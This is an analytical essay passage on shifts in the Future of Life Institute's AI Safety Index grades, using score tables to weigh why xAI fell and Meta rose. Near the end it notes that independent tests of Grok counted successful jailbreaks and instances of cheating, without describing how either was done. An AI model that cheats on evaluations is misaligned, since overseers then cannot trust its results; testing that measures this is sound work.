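xAI's Safety Frameworks grade is particularly odd. It fell from 1.50 to a D (between 1.0 and 1.3), although xAI changed little between the August and December 2025 versions of its framework, and some of the changes were improvements, such as a lower death toll in its definition of a catastrophe. A halo effect could explain the drop.

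Other companies' scores suggest a different explanation. The table compares the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) with those from July 2026.

| Company | Overall score | Change | Risk Assessment | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 to 1.32 | +0.22 | D to D+ | D to D+ | D- to D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 to 0.87 | -0.11 | D to F | D+ to D- | D+ to D |
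| Z.ai | 1.12 to 0.88 | -0.24 | D+ to F | D to F | C- to D |
| xAI | 1.17 to 0.65 | -0.52 | D to D- | D to F | C to D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 to 0.47 | -0.55 | D to F | D to F | C- to D- |

DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI, although it had no comparable scandal and its founder rarely speaks in public. All four companies that fell lost ground in each of these three domains. In Risk Assessment, xAI fell by only one step while the others dropped to an F. The panel seems to have become stricter with companies that publish little. The three Chinese developers lost 0.30 on average, so this general change could account for more than half of xAI's loss.

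That leaves about 0.2 points unexplained. The missing survey, a halo effect or a real decline at xAI could each account for the remainder. So could the changes to the panel, which two members had left and Trager had joined. Each panellist grades only some of the domains, so replacing one person could noticeably change a domain score.

Meta's rise is just as hard to interpret, because the grades don't show how much each of several changes contributed. Between the two editions, Meta published a new framework and a long test report, answered the survey, and kept its new flagship model's weights closed. Alexandr Wang had also taken charge of its AI work in 2025. Information Sharing, the domain where the panel credited Meta's change of attitude, accounted for 0.08 to 0.14 of the 0.22-point rise, but answering the survey also counts toward that domain's grade.

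The grades also cannot show whether closing the weights helped. The Institute stopped recommending more caution about releasing weights once Meta's flagship was closed, which is consistent with the panel having previously held openness against Meta, but also with the advice having become irrelevant.

### Comparing Meta and xAI with other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, even though OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b and Google has the open Gemma family. An open release therefore doesn't guarantee a low grade. This comparison is limited because the Index grades flagship models, and both companies keep theirs closed.

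Z.ai is a better comparison because its flagship is open. It got a C- in Current Harms, the domain where open weights matter most directly, while Meta and xAI, whose flagships are closed, got a D- and an F. Mistral and DeepSeek also have open flagships and did badly in this domain, but Future of Life Institute reviewers attributed their results to poor benchmark performance. Mistral complains that tests of a bare model ignore its customers' controls, which may explain some of that poor performance, but Z.ai's model faced the same disadvantage.

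The four lowest-ranked companies are all missing documents, but their leaders talk about AI in very different ways. Musk warns of extinction, Mistral's chief executive dismisses such warnings, and the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud rarely discuss extreme risks.

| Company, by rank | Safety framework | Answered 2026 survey | Public whistleblowing policy | Published rules for model behaviour | Overall grade |
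|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No | No | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | No | D- |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral | No | No | No | No | F |

A reader could nearly reproduce the ranking just by counting the documents, which supports the complaint that the Index rewards paperwork. Some of the match is automatic, because three of the four columns correspond to indicators and the fourth to a whole domain.

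Content matters too. Google DeepMind and Meta have the same two documents, but Google DeepMind scores 0.69 points higher. xAI has one more document than Alibaba Cloud but ranks below it. Alibaba Cloud got a C- in Current Harms and xAI got an F. That difference is worth between 0.17 and 0.33 points overall, enough to explain most or all of the 0.22-point gap between them.

These comparisons make it unlikely that openness or a leader's tone decides a company's rank. They don't rule out that the panel is biased against irreverence, because xAI is the only company in the Index that markets irreverence as a feature. The independent tests of Grok are better evidence on this point, since FAR.AI counted successful jailbreaks and Gray Swan counted cheating, and a rude joke would not have affected either result. But those tests cover only the models, so they can't show whether the panel judged xAI's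 governance fairly.

### What the missing survey could have cost xAI

The survey indicator itself is worth only about 0.07 points overall, so any large loss would have to come from the missing evidence.

Even if the missing survey response caused the whole fall in xAI's Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing scores since Winter 2025, when xAI did respond, correcting for it would still leave xAI well below Meta's overall score of 1.32. Restoring xAI's earlier scores of 1.20 and 2.20 in those domains would add between 1.4 and 2.4 points to the sum of its six domain scores, for an overall score between 0.88 and 1.05. That would raise its grade from an F to a D- or D and probably put it in fifth place.

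The estimate is almost certainly too generous. The panel still had xAI's 2025 answers on whistleblowing. DeepSeek answered neither survey, yet its governance grade also fell from a D to an F. Z.ai answered in 2026 but skipped the questions on whistleblowing, and got an F as well. xAI might therefore have failed in governance even if it had completed the survey, unless it had new policies to report.

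Meta's experience suggests a smaller effect. It skipped the Winter 2025 survey and answered the next one, and its grades in the same two domains rose enough to add between 0.08 and 0.21 points to its overall score. A gain of that size would lift xAI to 0.86 at most, just below Alibaba Cloud. Answering the survey probably accounts for only part of Meta's gain, because the company improved its published documents at the same time.

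The panel disagreed on how to treat missing evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. A reader who takes the more lenient view could reasonably raise a grade based only on missing evidence. That argument is weaker for xAI because the panel could criticise its published framework.

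No calculation can rule out that xAI has excellent undisclosed practices. The survey also asks about outside testing, models used inside the company, and safety teams, so strong answers could have raised grades in other domains too. A large effect is unlikely, however, because xAI answered the survey for all three earlier editions and its best overall score was 1.23, lower than Meta's present score and far below Google DeepMind's 2.01.
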